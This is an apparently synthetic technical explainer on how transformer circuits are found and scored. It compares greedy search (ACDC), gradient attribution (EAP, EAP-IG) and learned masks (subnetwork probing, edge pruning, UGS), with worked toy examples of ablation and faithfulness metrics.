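# How learned masks compare with greedy search and attribution methods for finding circuits in transformers

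## Circuits, ablation and how a found circuit is scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, based on its weights and internal activations. Much of this work involves looking for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is claimed to carry out one task. Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, through long series of experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) automated part of this work, and there are now three families of search methods. Greedy search removes connections one at a time, gradient attribution estimates the effect of every connection at once, and learned masks attach a trainable number to each connection. Which family does better depends on how circuits are scored, and the two usual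 scoring methods can give conflicting results.

### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Every component takes its input from a running sum called the residual stream and adds its output back to it.

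Because the residual stream is a sum, we can split a component's input into one term for each earlier component and change one term without changing the others. This gives a graph whose nodes are the heads, the MLPs, the input embedding and the final output. An edge from node u to node v is u's term in v's input. Edges can therefore connect non-adjacent layers. For example, a head in layer 2 has a direct edge to a head in layer 9.

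Even a small model has a great many edges. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A head in its last layer receives terms from 144 earlier nodes through each of three inputs, called the query, key and value. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. Conmy and colleagues put the total at about 32,000 edges, and for one task their algorithm kept 68 of them. A circuit's sparsity is the share of edges it leaves out.

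The standard example task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does this. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified, three-step version of that circuit. A duplicate-token head detects that "John" occurs twice, an S-inhibition head passes this on, and a name-mover head raises the score of every name in the sentence except the inhibited one. In graph terms, the claim is that a few heads and the edges between them are enough for IOI, and that the thousands of other edges do not matter to it.

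### What replaces an ablated edge

Ablation tests such a claim by replacing an activation so that it no longer carries information about the input. Ablating a node changes its output for every later component, while ablating an edge changes it for only one receiver. Both require a replacement vector for the receiving component to compute with, and there are four common choices.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Zero is often not a neutral value, meaning the value the component would output if it had nothing to contribute. A component may add the same constant to the stream on every input, and later components trained with that constant can come to depend on it. Gupta and colleagues point out that components outside the circuit can still contribute a constant even in models trained specifically so that those components do not influence the answer.

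Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a dataset. This keeps the constant part of the activation and removes whatever varies from prompt to prompt. It assumes that the average is a sensible input for the rest of the network. Conmy and colleagues cite an objection by Chan and colleagues that both zero and mean ablation take the model too far from activations that could actually occur. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the measured quality of the hand-found IOI circuit rises steadily with the size of the dataset used to compute the average.

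Counterfactual ablation replaces an activation with the one the model has on a paired, altered input. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), pairs each IOI prompt with one in which a third person does the giving, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". The replacement values are real activations, but the choice of pair is still an assumption, because ablation removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. Mueller and colleagues therefore hold that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

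Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, replaces a component's output with a constant vector tuned by gradient descent to do as little harm as possible. MIB's version starts the vector at the component's mean and trains it to reduce the model's task loss while the component is fixed to that vector. The aim is for any remaining damage to come from the missing information, not from a poorly chosen replacement. The method assumes that the best constant fairly represents the component's absence. But a constant tuned on the task's data could also help the model slightly by supplying what the answers have in common, such as all being names.

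The choice of ablation can substantially change a circuit's score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders held the IOI circuit fixed and varied only the ablation. Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating nodes. Counterfactual ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was clear only for nodes and was not statistically significant for edges. When they specified the edges separately for each token position, which they think best represents what Wang and colleagues proposed, the median score was well above 100% of the full model's performance. Readers therefore need to know which ablation was used to interpret such a percentage.

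### Scoring against a known circuit

If the true circuit is known, each edge in a found circuit can be marked right or wrong. Tracr and InterpBench both provide models with known circuits. Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights, while InterpBench, a collection by Gupta and colleagues, trains transformers to compute along a prescribed circuit. Conmy and colleagues also used hand-found circuits as the reference, though they called their measures imperfect. That caution seems right. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran several hand-found circuits on new prompts with everything outside them ablated. The IOI circuit gave the full model's answer 99% of the time, but the published circuit for Docstring, a task of completing a Python function's documentation, did so 34% of the time.

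Two rates describe a found circuit. The true positive rate is the share of the true edges it contains, and the false positive rate is the share of all other edges it contains. A method that ranks edges gives a pair of rates at every cut-off, and plotting these pairs gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUROC) is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance.

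Consider a toy model with two heads, A in the first layer and B in the second. If we ignore the direct edge from input to output, five edges remain. In this example, the known circuit runs from input to A to B to output, and a method ranks the five edges in the order below.

| Edges kept | Edge added | In the known circuit? | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B → output | yes | 1/3 | 0 |
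| 2 | A → B | yes | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | A → output | no | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | input → A | yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | input → B | no | 1 | 1 |

The curve is at height 2/3 while the false positive rate goes from 0 to 1/2, and at 1 from there on. The area under it is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1 = 5/6, or about 0.83. Counting pairs gives the same number. The three true and two false edges make six pairs of one true and one false edge, and the ranking puts the true edge first in five of them.

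Some methods return a set of edges without ranking them. Conmy and colleagues ran such methods many times with different thresholds or penalties, plotted one point per run, and joined the best points with pessimistic segments to get a curve.

AUROC can make a method look better than it is when the graph is large and true edges are rare. In a graph of 32,000 edges with a circuit of about 70, a false positive rate of 1% means about 320 false edges, more than four for every true one. A method can therefore have an AUROC of 0.99 and still return mostly false edges at any cut-off that captures most of the circuit.

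### Scoring by faithfulness

Nobody knows the correct circuit for a task in an ordinary language model. Researchers can instead measure a circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely the model matches the full model on the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

One measure compares the whole output distributions of the full model and the circuit. If the full model gives probability p(y) to each possible next token y, and the circuit gives q(y), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over all y of p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y)). It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For example, if the full model gives "Mary" 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and the circuit gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. The divergence is averaged over many prompts, and a lower average means the circuit matches the full model more closely.

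The other measure looks only at the answers that matter to the task. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. The logit difference m is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m(N) is the logit difference of the full network, m(C) that of the circuit with all else ablated, and m(∅) that of the empty circuit, the network with every edge ablated. Under counterfactual ablation the empty circuit simply produces the model's output on the altered prompt. With Bob doing the giving, the model has little reason to prefer Mary to John, so m(∅) should be near zero. If m(N) is 3.0, m(∅) is 0.2 and m(C) is 2.4, then f is 2.2/2.8, or 0.79: the circuit recovers 79% of the gap.

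The two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a circuit gives "Mary" 0.2, "John" 0.05 and "the" 0.75. The odds between the two names are still four to one, so the logit difference is the same as in the full model above and f is 1. But the KL divergence is 1.39, about seven times that of the circuit that could not tell the names apart. Because f compares averages, it can also be 1 for a circuit that is far too confident on half of the prompts and not nearly confident enough on the other half.

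The score f can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that a value above 1 means the circuit scores higher than the full model. A negative value means it scores lower than the fully ablated model. Values above 1 arise easily because models contain components that push against the correct answer, and leaving these out of the circuit raises the logit difference above the full model's.

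### From one circuit to a method: CPR and CMD

Faithfulness belongs to a single circuit of a single size, and nearly any method looks good if it may keep enough edges. MIB therefore measures f at many sizes and reports an area. Let C_k be the circuit that a method returns when it may keep a fraction k of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve:

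CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk.

The integrated circuit-model distance, CMD, is the area between that curve and the line f = 1:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

Higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. Including a node counts as including all of its outgoing edges, so methods that select nodes can be plotted on the same axis as methods that select edges.

Mueller and colleagues introduced two scores because people had used "faithfulness" for two purposes: finding the parts of the model that help with the task, and finding everything that affects the task, including harmful parts. For CPR, the benchmark builds circuits from the edges with the highest signed scores, which favours helpful edges. For CMD, it uses the edges whose scores are largest in absolute value. A circuit that outperforms the full model raises CPR and worsens CMD. A method whose circuits matched the model exactly at every size would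 have a CPR of 1, but MIB's table contains values as high as 3.20. Such high values are a sign that the circuits outperform the full model.

Evaluating every circuit size is impractical, so MIB uses ten: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring measurements with straight lines and adds up the areas of the resulting strips. Each strip counts in proportion to its width, so the smallest circuits contribute very little.

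If a random ranking of edges recovers nothing (f = 0) at every size up to half of the graph, only the last strip, from 50% to 100%, adds to CPR. At 100% the circuit is the full model, so f must be 1. The strip is 0.5 wide and its height rises from 0 to 1, an average of 0.5, so CPR is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For CMD, the distance from 1 is 1 over the first half, which gives 0.5 (strictly 0.499, as the grid begins at 0.1%). The distance falls from 1 to 0 over the last strip, which adds 0.25, so CMD is about 0.75.

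Mueller and colleagues ran this control by giving each edge a random score between −1 and 1, building the circuits and averaging over three random seeds. For GPT-2 small on IOI, they report a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. A randomly chosen half of the model's edges evidently contributes almost nothing to IOI performance on average.

In the worked case, a useless ranking gets a CPR of 0.25 rather than 0, entirely because of a straight line drawn across a range with no measurements. If f actually stayed at zero until 90% of the edges were in place, the true area would be far smaller. As long as f never exceeds 1, the CPR and CMD of the same family of circuits add up to 1. The random rankings on Qwen-2.5, another of the benchmark's models, fit this, with a CPR of 0.28 and a CMD of 0.72 on IOI.

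### How a faithful circuit can have the wrong edges

High faithfulness does not guarantee that a circuit has the right edges. The simplest reason is that needless edges do not lower it. In the toy model above, suppose that the edge from A to the output carries nothing useful. A circuit that includes this edge behaves just like one that does not, so its faithfulness is the same, but its false positive rate is 1/2. Only the limit on size discourages such edges, and only weakly when it allows more edges than the circuit needs.

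A found circuit can lack true edges for several reasons, one of which follows from counterfactual ablation. The two IOI prompts are identical until the third name. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations up to that point are identical too. If a head contributes only through its activations on the first clause, ablation replaces them with the same values. Omitting the head then doesn't change the circuit's output, however much the model depends on it. With a different counterfactual, the same omission could severely reduce the circuit's performance.

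Redundancy is another reason. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small contains backup name movers, heads that become active only when the main name movers are ablated. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the behaviour disappears when each group alone takes its counterfactual values. The main name movers scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74, because the backups largely make up for the loss of the main heads. With downstream components held fixed, so that nothing could compensate, the main name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. A method that tests components one at a time can therefore underrate the heads that normally produce the behaviour. A circuit with the main heads and no backups may well be faithful, but it will be marked incomplete if the answer key lists the backups.

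One can try to catch such omissions by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls this completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and ablating it reduces task performance as much as ablating the entire model. If backups outside the circuit take over, the circuit fails the test, as it should. Mueller and colleagues are sceptical of completeness as an automatic score, since it is easy to wreck performance without removing the whole circuit. This is partly why they added an InterpBench model to MIB. Its edges are known, so AUROC over them penalises omissions directly.

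Experiments by Geng and colleagues give direct evidence that circuits with the wrong edges can match behaviour very well. They ran four search methods on InterpBench models and made each return circuits of exactly the known circuit's size. On one task, the known circuit gave the full model's answers on 97.78% of held-out prompts, while the circuits found by gradient attribution with averaged gradients (EAP-IG) averaged 100%. Since the found circuits behave differently from the known circuit but are the same size, they must each lack at least one of its edges and include an equal number from outside it. Some of the missing edges may be trivial, though, because InterpBench specifies its circuits by node, and Geng and colleagues converted them by keeping every outgoing edge of each node, including any idle ones.

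Their main experiment tests whether KL faithfulness can identify the better of two circuits. They randomly edited known and hand-found circuits, keeping the size fixed, and measured how often the circuit that agrees less often with the full model on new prompts got the higher score. With zero ablation, the errors can be frequent and large. On one InterpBench task, the worse circuit got the higher score in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an edited one, and its agreement was on average 61 percentage points lower. When activations from other prompts were used instead of zeros, the worse circuit got the higher score in 1.1% of comparisons on the same task.

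Part of that contrast arises because Geng and colleagues also use activations from other prompts when they measure agreement on new prompts, so zero ablation has to predict behaviour under a different ablation. In the fairer test, which uses the same kind of replacement on both sides, the error rate between pairs of edited circuits ran from 0.7% to 16.3% across fourteen tasks, usually with small losses. "Worse" here refers to behaviour, not overlap with the known edges, so the experiment doesn't show how often faithfulness and AUROC would pick different circuits. The results do make it risky to treat a small lead in faithfulness as a sign of a better circuit.

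## How greedy search, gradient attribution and learned masks find circuits

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, frames circuit discovery as the optimisation problem of finding the most faithful circuit with at least a given sparsity. Trying every circuit is infeasible because GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, and so about 2^32,000 candidate circuits. Practical methods instead estimate what each edge contributes and build a circuit from the estimates. They differ mainly in whether, during estimation, the other edges are intact, already partly pruned, or changing at the same time.

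### Ablating one edge at a time

The most direct estimate is exact edge activation patching. One applies counterfactual ablation to a single edge, leaves the rest of the model intact, and records how far a metric L, such as the logit difference, moves:

effect of edge e = |L(original prompt, e set to its counterfactual value) − L(original prompt)|.

Averaging over many prompt pairs gives one number per edge, and the edges with the largest numbers form the circuit. This method needs a separate forward pass for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ran it on the small Docstring model but not on GPT-2 small, because it would have taken too much compute.

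Even an exact number of this kind measures an edge's effect when the rest of the model is intact. Faithfulness is measured on a circuit, where nearly all the other edges have been removed, and an edge can matter in one setting but not the other.

### ACDC: removing edges in sequence

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), the greedy search of Conmy and colleagues, also ablates edges one at a time, but it leaves unimportant edges ablated while it tests the rest.

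1. Start with the full graph and put the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and ablate it, on top of all the edges removed so far.
3. Measure how much this raises the average KL divergence from the full model. If the rise is below a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. When all of the node's incoming edges have had their turn, go on to the next node.

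The two-head toy model from the previous section shows the procedure at work. The divergences are invented, and τ is 0.05.

| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence with the edge ablated | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | keep |
| A → output | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | remove |
| A → B | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.60 | keep |
| input → B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | remove |
| input → A | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.70 | keep |

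Only the path from input to A to B to output remains, with a divergence of 0.04. Working backwards is convenient because a node with no outgoing edges left can't affect the output. Removing its incoming edges then doesn't raise the divergence, so the search removes them too.

The threshold τ limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total rise. The final divergence is the sum of the changes from all the removals, so it is only guaranteed to stay below τ times the number of removed edges. With τ at 0.01 and 30,000 removals, that bound is 300, which is too high to be useful. In practice the sum can be far smaller, since many edges have almost no effect and removing an edge can even lower the divergence. But a user who wants a circuit of a certain quality or size still has to try several thresholds and check the results.

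The result can also depend on the order in which the search tests edges, because it never restores an edge it has removed, even if later removals would have made that edge important. Conmy and colleagues normally go from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. On the induction task, where a model continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, they got better circuits by going through the heads in the opposite order. A head's number is unrelated to its function, so this sensitivity is purely a weakness of the procedure.

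The search can use a task metric instead of the KL divergence, but this causes other problems. Conmy and colleagues tried an early version that maximised the logit difference on IOI. During a single run, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the hand-found circuit. A rule based on matching the full model's value works badly when the metric varies this much. Whenever the current circuit's logit difference is higher than the full model's, removing a helpful component brings the two closer together, so the search removes it.

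### EAP: a linear estimate for every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues introduced, avoids the separate runs by using a gradient. The gradient of L at a component's input is a vector that gives, for each entry of the input, how fast L changes as that entry changes. If L were a straight-line function of the input, multiplying this slope by the size of a change would give the exact effect of the change. EAP proceeds as if it were:

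score(u → v) = (u's counterfactual output − u's original output) · (gradient of L at v's input).

The dot stands for a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results.

The residual stream saves computation because it makes v's input a plain sum, and the gradient with respect to any one term of a sum equals the gradient with respect to the whole. In GPT-2 small, 157 components send output and 445 inputs receive it, counting each head's query, key and value separately. Two forward passes give the 157 differences and one backward pass gives the 445 gradients. Each of the roughly 32,000 scores is the product of one difference and one gradient.

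Syed and colleagues average the scores over prompt pairs, take absolute values and keep the k highest-scoring edges. The same product, computed for a component's whole output instead of a single edge, is essentially the head importance score (HISP) that Conmy and colleagues used as a baseline.

EAP does not work with the KL divergence because every edge would get a score of zero. The intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, and the gradient at a minimum is zero. EAP therefore needs a task metric such as the logit difference, which requires deciding which answers to include.

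Saturation causes a subtler failure. Suppose an edge carries a single number a, and the metric is L(a) = min(a, 1), which rises with a up to 1 and is flat from there on. On the original prompt a is 4, and on the counterfactual prompt it is 0. Ablating the edge takes L from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the gradient at a = 4 is 0, so the attribution score is (0 − 4) × 0 = 0, and the edge falls to the bottom of the ranking even though the whole result depends on it.

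The score can also overestimate the effect. If a is 0 on the original prompt and 4 on the counterfactual, the true effect is +1, but the slope at the starting point is 1, so the score is 4 × 1 = 4. Errors like these could occur in many places in a transformer. For example, when an attention head already puts nearly all of its attention on one token, a small change in its query has little effect, but a large change could redirect its attention completely.

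Syed and colleagues found that EAP overestimated the effects of some edges on the Docstring task, where its scores correlated only weakly with exact patching (R² of 0.27). For each of the worst outliers, they gradually moved the edge's activation from its original to its counterfactual value and plotted the metric along the way. The curve bent, so its initial slope overstated the total change.

### EAP-IG: averaging the slope along a path

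A natural fix is to average the slope over several points on the way to the counterfactual value, a method called integrated gradients. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits Hanna and colleagues with adding it to EAP, and the combined method is called EAP-IG.

In the saturating example, four evenly spaced points between 4 and 0 are 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The slopes there are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.25, so the score is (0 − 4) × 0.25 = −1, the true effect. The two match because the average slope along a path, multiplied by the path's length, equals the total change. With only a few points the average is an approximation, and more points require more passes through the model.

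There are two versions, which differ in what moves along the path. The input variant blends the embeddings of the two prompts. It runs the whole model on a series of blends, from mostly counterfactual to fully original, and averages the gradient at each receiver's input:

score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · (1/m) × Σₖ (gradient of L at v's input when the model runs on x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)),

where u and u′ are the sender's original and counterfactual outputs, x and x′ are the embeddings of the two prompts, and k goes from 1 to m. The activation variant keeps the original prompt and moves the sender's own output in steps from u to u′, again averaging the gradients that result.

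The input and activation variants can give different scores because a sender's output need not change at a constant rate as the prompts are blended. In the saturating metric example, if a = 4t², where t is the original prompt's share in the blend, a still runs from 0 to 4. The slope is 1 only while a is below 1, which means t is below 0.5. The average slope over the blends is then 0.5, so the input variant's score is −4 × 0.5 = −2, twice the true effect. The activation variant still gives −1. Both variants keep the edge off the bottom of the ranking, but the score is guaranteed to be exact only if nothing except the edge's own value changes along the path.

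Both variants can also use the KL divergence, because the output at the intermediate points differs from the full model's and the gradient no longer has to be zero.

### What all learned masks have in common

Learned masks turn the choice of edges into a training problem. The model's weights stay fixed. Each edge from u to v gets a number z between 0 and 1 that blends the original with the counterfactual value:

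v's input = Σᵤ [zᵤᵥ × (u's original output) + (1 − zᵤᵥ) × (u's counterfactual output)].

At z = 1 the edge is intact and at z = 0 it is fully ablated. Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks together to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = (average distance between the full model's output and the masked model's) + (penalty that grows with the masks).

The distance is usually the KL divergence, and the penalty is what drives edges out of the circuit.

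Mask training and attribution rely on the same calculation. By the formula for v's input, the derivative of any metric with respect to a mask is the difference between u's original and counterfactual outputs, multiplied by the gradient at v's input. When every mask is 1, this derivative is the EAP score with its sign reversed. So if the distance were EAP's metric, the first step of training would use exactly the information that EAP uses. Training then recomputes the gradients after each step, with other edges already partly ablated, so an edge that looked useless at first can become valuable once competing edges have been weakened.

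A serious defect of plain masks is that training may leave their values between 0 and 1. Imagine a single edge whose distance term is (1 − z)² and whose penalty is 0.8 × z. The total is 1 if the edge is removed (z = 0) and 0.8 if it is kept (z = 1), but the minimum is 0.64, at z = 0.6. A circuit must either include the edge or leave it out, and rounding the mask to 1 yields a different model from the one that training optimised. When thousands of masks have such values, the difference could be large. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives this as the reason for not optimising masks directly. The methods below all sample masks at random during training instead, and learn the parameters of the sampling distribution.

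### Subnetwork probing, on nodes and on edges

Cao, Sanh and Rush originally developed subnetwork probing (SP) to find the part of a language model that holds a piece of linguistic information. They trained the masks together with a small classifier that read the information from the model's internal states. Conmy and colleagues dropped the classifier and replaced the training loss with the KL divergence from the full model. They also blended activations with counterfactual values instead of scaling weights towards zero.

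In Conmy and colleagues' version, each node has one mask, which acts on the node's entire output. The penalty has a fixed weight λ, and a larger λ gives a smaller circuit. The circuit's size is hard to predict from λ, so they trained with 32 values of λ between 0.01 and 250 to cover a range of sizes. After training, they rounded each mask to 0 or 1 and counted every edge between two remaining nodes as part of the circuit.

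That last step limits how precise node SP can be. In the two-head toy model, the true circuit uses both heads, so node SP must keep both. The circuit then contains all five edges, including the two false ones, which training cannot remove. Scoring the circuit edge by edge therefore penalises node SP for not separating true edges from false ones, which it cannot do.

Edge SP gives each edge its own mask. Gupta and colleagues rightly treat it as a separate method from node SP, because the choice between masking nodes and masking edges matters a lot. Li and Janson built a similar edge-level baseline, which they call HardConcrete Gradient Sampling after the distribution it draws masks from.

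### Edge pruning: hard-concrete masks and a sparsity target

Edge pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, uses that same distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma devised in 2018 for making neural networks smaller. The idea is to draw a random number between 0 and 1, stretch it a little beyond both ends, and cut off the excess. This makes exact zeros and ones common while leaving a smooth stretch in between through which gradients can flow. For each edge, with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

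s = σ((2/3) × log(u/(1 − u)) + log α),

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2 × s − 0.1)).

Here σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and log α is the parameter that training adjusts. At log α = 0, the mask is exactly 1 in about 3% of draws, exactly 0 in another 3%, and in between the rest of the time. At log α = 5, it is exactly 1 in about 98% of draws. As training moves an edge's log α away from 0, its mask is more often exactly 0 or 1, so rounding the mask at the end changes less.

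Edge pruning also replaces SP's fixed penalty with a target. If s now stands for the current sparsity and t for the target, the added loss is

λ₁ × (t − s) + λ₂ × (t − s)².

Gradient descent changes the masks to lower the loss, while gradient ascent changes λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, so the penalty keeps growing as long as the circuit is too large. The target sparsity rises steadily from 0 during training so that edges are removed gradually. Training tends to stop slightly short of the target, and Bhaskar and colleagues advise setting it above 1, a sparsity no circuit can reach, to get very small circuits.

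They found that it was hard to reach high sparsity with edge masks alone, so they added a second set of masks, one for each sending node. An edge is present only if both its own mask and its sender's mask are on, so switching off one node removes all of its outgoing edges. The sparsity term covers only the edge masks, which is safe because node masks can only remove edges.

Giving every edge its own mask also means that each component receives a different mix of earlier outputs. A single running sum is therefore no longer enough, and the model has to store all earlier outputs separately, which takes more memory.

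### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson start by asking, for each edge, how much the loss changes on average when the edge goes from fully in the circuit to fully out, with the other edges in or out according to the current best guess. One could estimate this by comparing random circuits that contain the edge with random circuits that lack it. They report that these estimates are poor because nearly all of the variation comes from the thousands of other edges.

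Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) gets the same quantity from gradients. It draws the blend value α of one edge uniformly between 0 and 1. The average slope of the loss with respect to α then equals the loss at α = 1 minus the loss at α = 0. EAP-IG relies on the same identity, but UGS sets the other edges according to the current guess at the circuit instead of letting them all change with the prompt.

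Each edge has a probability θ, the current estimate of the chance that it belongs in the circuit. For every training example, UGS draws α for each edge as follows, with w = θ(1 − θ):

- with probability w, a random value between 0 and 1 (partial ablation);
- with probability θ − w/2, the value 1 (fully kept);
- with probability 1 − θ − w/2, the value 0 (fully ablated).

For an edge with θ = 0.8, w = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. UGS partially ablates this edge with probability 0.16, keeps it fully with probability 0.8 − 0.08 = 0.72, and ablates it fully with probability 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12. The average α is 0.72 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.8, which equals θ.

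Only the partial draws give UGS information about the edge itself. The others just set the edge's state in the circuit while gradients flow to its neighbours. Partial draws are more frequent for edges whose place in the circuit is still undecided. Li and Janson generally use batches of 60, with five prompts each repeated twelve times with different draws. In such a batch, an edge at θ = 0.5 gets fifteen partial draws on average, an edge at 0.8 gets about ten, and an edge at 0.99 gets fewer than one.

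The method relies on the approximation that partially ablating other edges does not distort the slope for this one. Li and Janson argue that this should hold when few edges are partially ablated at the same time. However, many are at the start of training. They give every edge an initial θ of about 0.73, for which w is about 0.2, so about 6,400 of the 32,491 edges they count in GPT-2 small are partially ablated at once. This share falls as the probabilities move towards 0 and 1.

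UGS uses a fixed penalty per edge, λ, as SP does. Li and Janson interpret λ much like ACDC's threshold, so an edge should stay if removing it would raise the loss by more than λ. They increase the penalty by up to 50% for edges at nodes that have few other edges in the circuit, to discourage circuits that include many components with only a few edges each. By the end, nearly every θ is close to 0 or 1. In their hard-concrete baseline, many edges were still not clearly in or out of the circuit after 10,000 batches.

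Learned masks are also better suited to optimal ablation, which needs replacement constants tuned to each circuit. ACDC and EAP would have to retune these constants for every candidate circuit, whereas HardConcrete Gradient Sampling and UGS can train them and the masks by gradient descent in the same run.

### From scores and masks to a circuit

None of these methods except ACDC directly produces a set of edges. The others produce numbers, and somebody has to decide where to cut.

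| Method | What the user sets | An edge stays if | To get a different size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | threshold τ | its ablation raised the divergence by at least τ | search again |
| EAP, EAP-IG | number of edges n | its score is among the n highest | cut the same ranking elsewhere |
| Node SP | penalty λ | the masks of both its nodes round to 1 | train again |
| Edge SP | penalty λ | its mask rounds to 1 | train again |
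| Edge pruning | target sparsity | its own mask and its sender's mask round to 1 | train again |
| UGS | penalty λ | its probability θ is above 0.5 | train again |

Attribution is easier to use than learned masks when a benchmark requires circuits of many sizes, as Mueller and colleagues' does, because one ranking of edges supplies all of them, and each circuit contains the smaller ones. One can also rank edges by their trained masks and cut at any size. But a trained mask close to 1 indicates only that the edge belongs in a circuit of the trained size. The loss did not measure whether that edge should be among the last removed as the circuit gets much smaller.

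The top n edges in a ranking may not connect the input to the output. In the previous section, the toy model's ranking began with B → output and A → B. Both are true edges, but a circuit with only these two has a faithfulness of 0 until the edge from the input to A is added. Without that edge, A receives its counterfactual input and passes on its counterfactual output, and B does the same. Li and Janson avoid this problem in UGS and their hard-concrete baseline by deleting, at every training step, any edge that does not lie on a path from input to output.

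### Single, sequential and joint judgements

Attribution scores each edge separately, ACDC tests edges in sequence, and learned masks optimize them jointly. Whether this difference matters depends on how strongly the edges interact, as two small cases show.

Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Two heads supply x and y, both equal to 1. The output is 1 if either head is present and 0 if both are missing, as with a component and its backup. Exact patching gives each edge an effect of zero, because the other edge keeps the output at 1. The slope is also zero, so EAP misses both edges, as HISP did in the experiment. ACDC removed whichever edge it tested first and then kept the other.

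The two variants of EAP-IG give different results in this case. The activation variant changes one head at a time and finds nothing. In the input variant, if x and y both fall from 1 to 0 as the prompt changes, the slope is 1 over the second half of the path, and each edge scores −0.5. The two scores add up to −1, the effect of losing both. "Singly" is therefore a little too strong for the input variant, which scores each edge separately but measures the slopes while everything changes together.

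Now suppose that two edges each carry a 1 and that the receiver uses only the difference between them. Ablating both leaves the result unchanged, but ablating one alone shifts the difference by 1. Exact patching and EAP therefore rate both edges as important. ACDC keeps both at any threshold below the increase in distance caused by that shift, because it doesn't test removing them together. Training the masks jointly can remove both edges. If the distance is (z₁ − z₂)², lowering both masks by the same amount doesn't change it, so the penalty can push both masks down to zero.

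Bhaskar and colleagues criticise EAP for ignoring whether other edges are present, and ACDC for failing to capture how edges interact. The criticism of ACDC is somewhat overstated, because ACDC tests each edge with all earlier removals in place and so does capture interactions with edges that are already gone. But it can't account for later removals or revisit an edge it has already tested. Learned masks can do both, since an edge's mask value may fall early in training and recover later.

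That advantage may not show up in practice, for several reasons. First, the training objective may not match the researcher's goal. In the case of the two heads with x and y, a circuit with one of them matches the full model perfectly. Including the second head adds λ to the penalty without improving faithfulness, so the best solution leaves it out. Conmy and colleagues found that SP recovered only one of the two, along with some nodes that don't belong in the circuit. More training would not recover the other head. Joint training should therefore keep one working route where individual scores may keep none, but the objective doesn't reward keeping a backup.

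Gradient descent may also fail to find the best solution. With plain masks and a squared distance, the loss for the two heads depends only on the sum of their masks. At λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the sum is 0.9. If both masks start at 1, they end at 0.45 each, and rounding removes both heads and destroys the behaviour. Sampling each head as either in or out mitigates this. The loss is then high only in draws where both heads are out, which makes equal probabilities unstable, and a small random nudge sends one probability towards 1 and the other towards 0. Which head survives is random, so two training runs can return different circuits that are equally faithful.

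The gradients used to train masks are also approximate. They reflect interactions between edges in models where many edges carry a blend of two activations, and a component may respond to a blend in a way it never would to either activation alone. If so, training could select edges that work well together only in the blended model.

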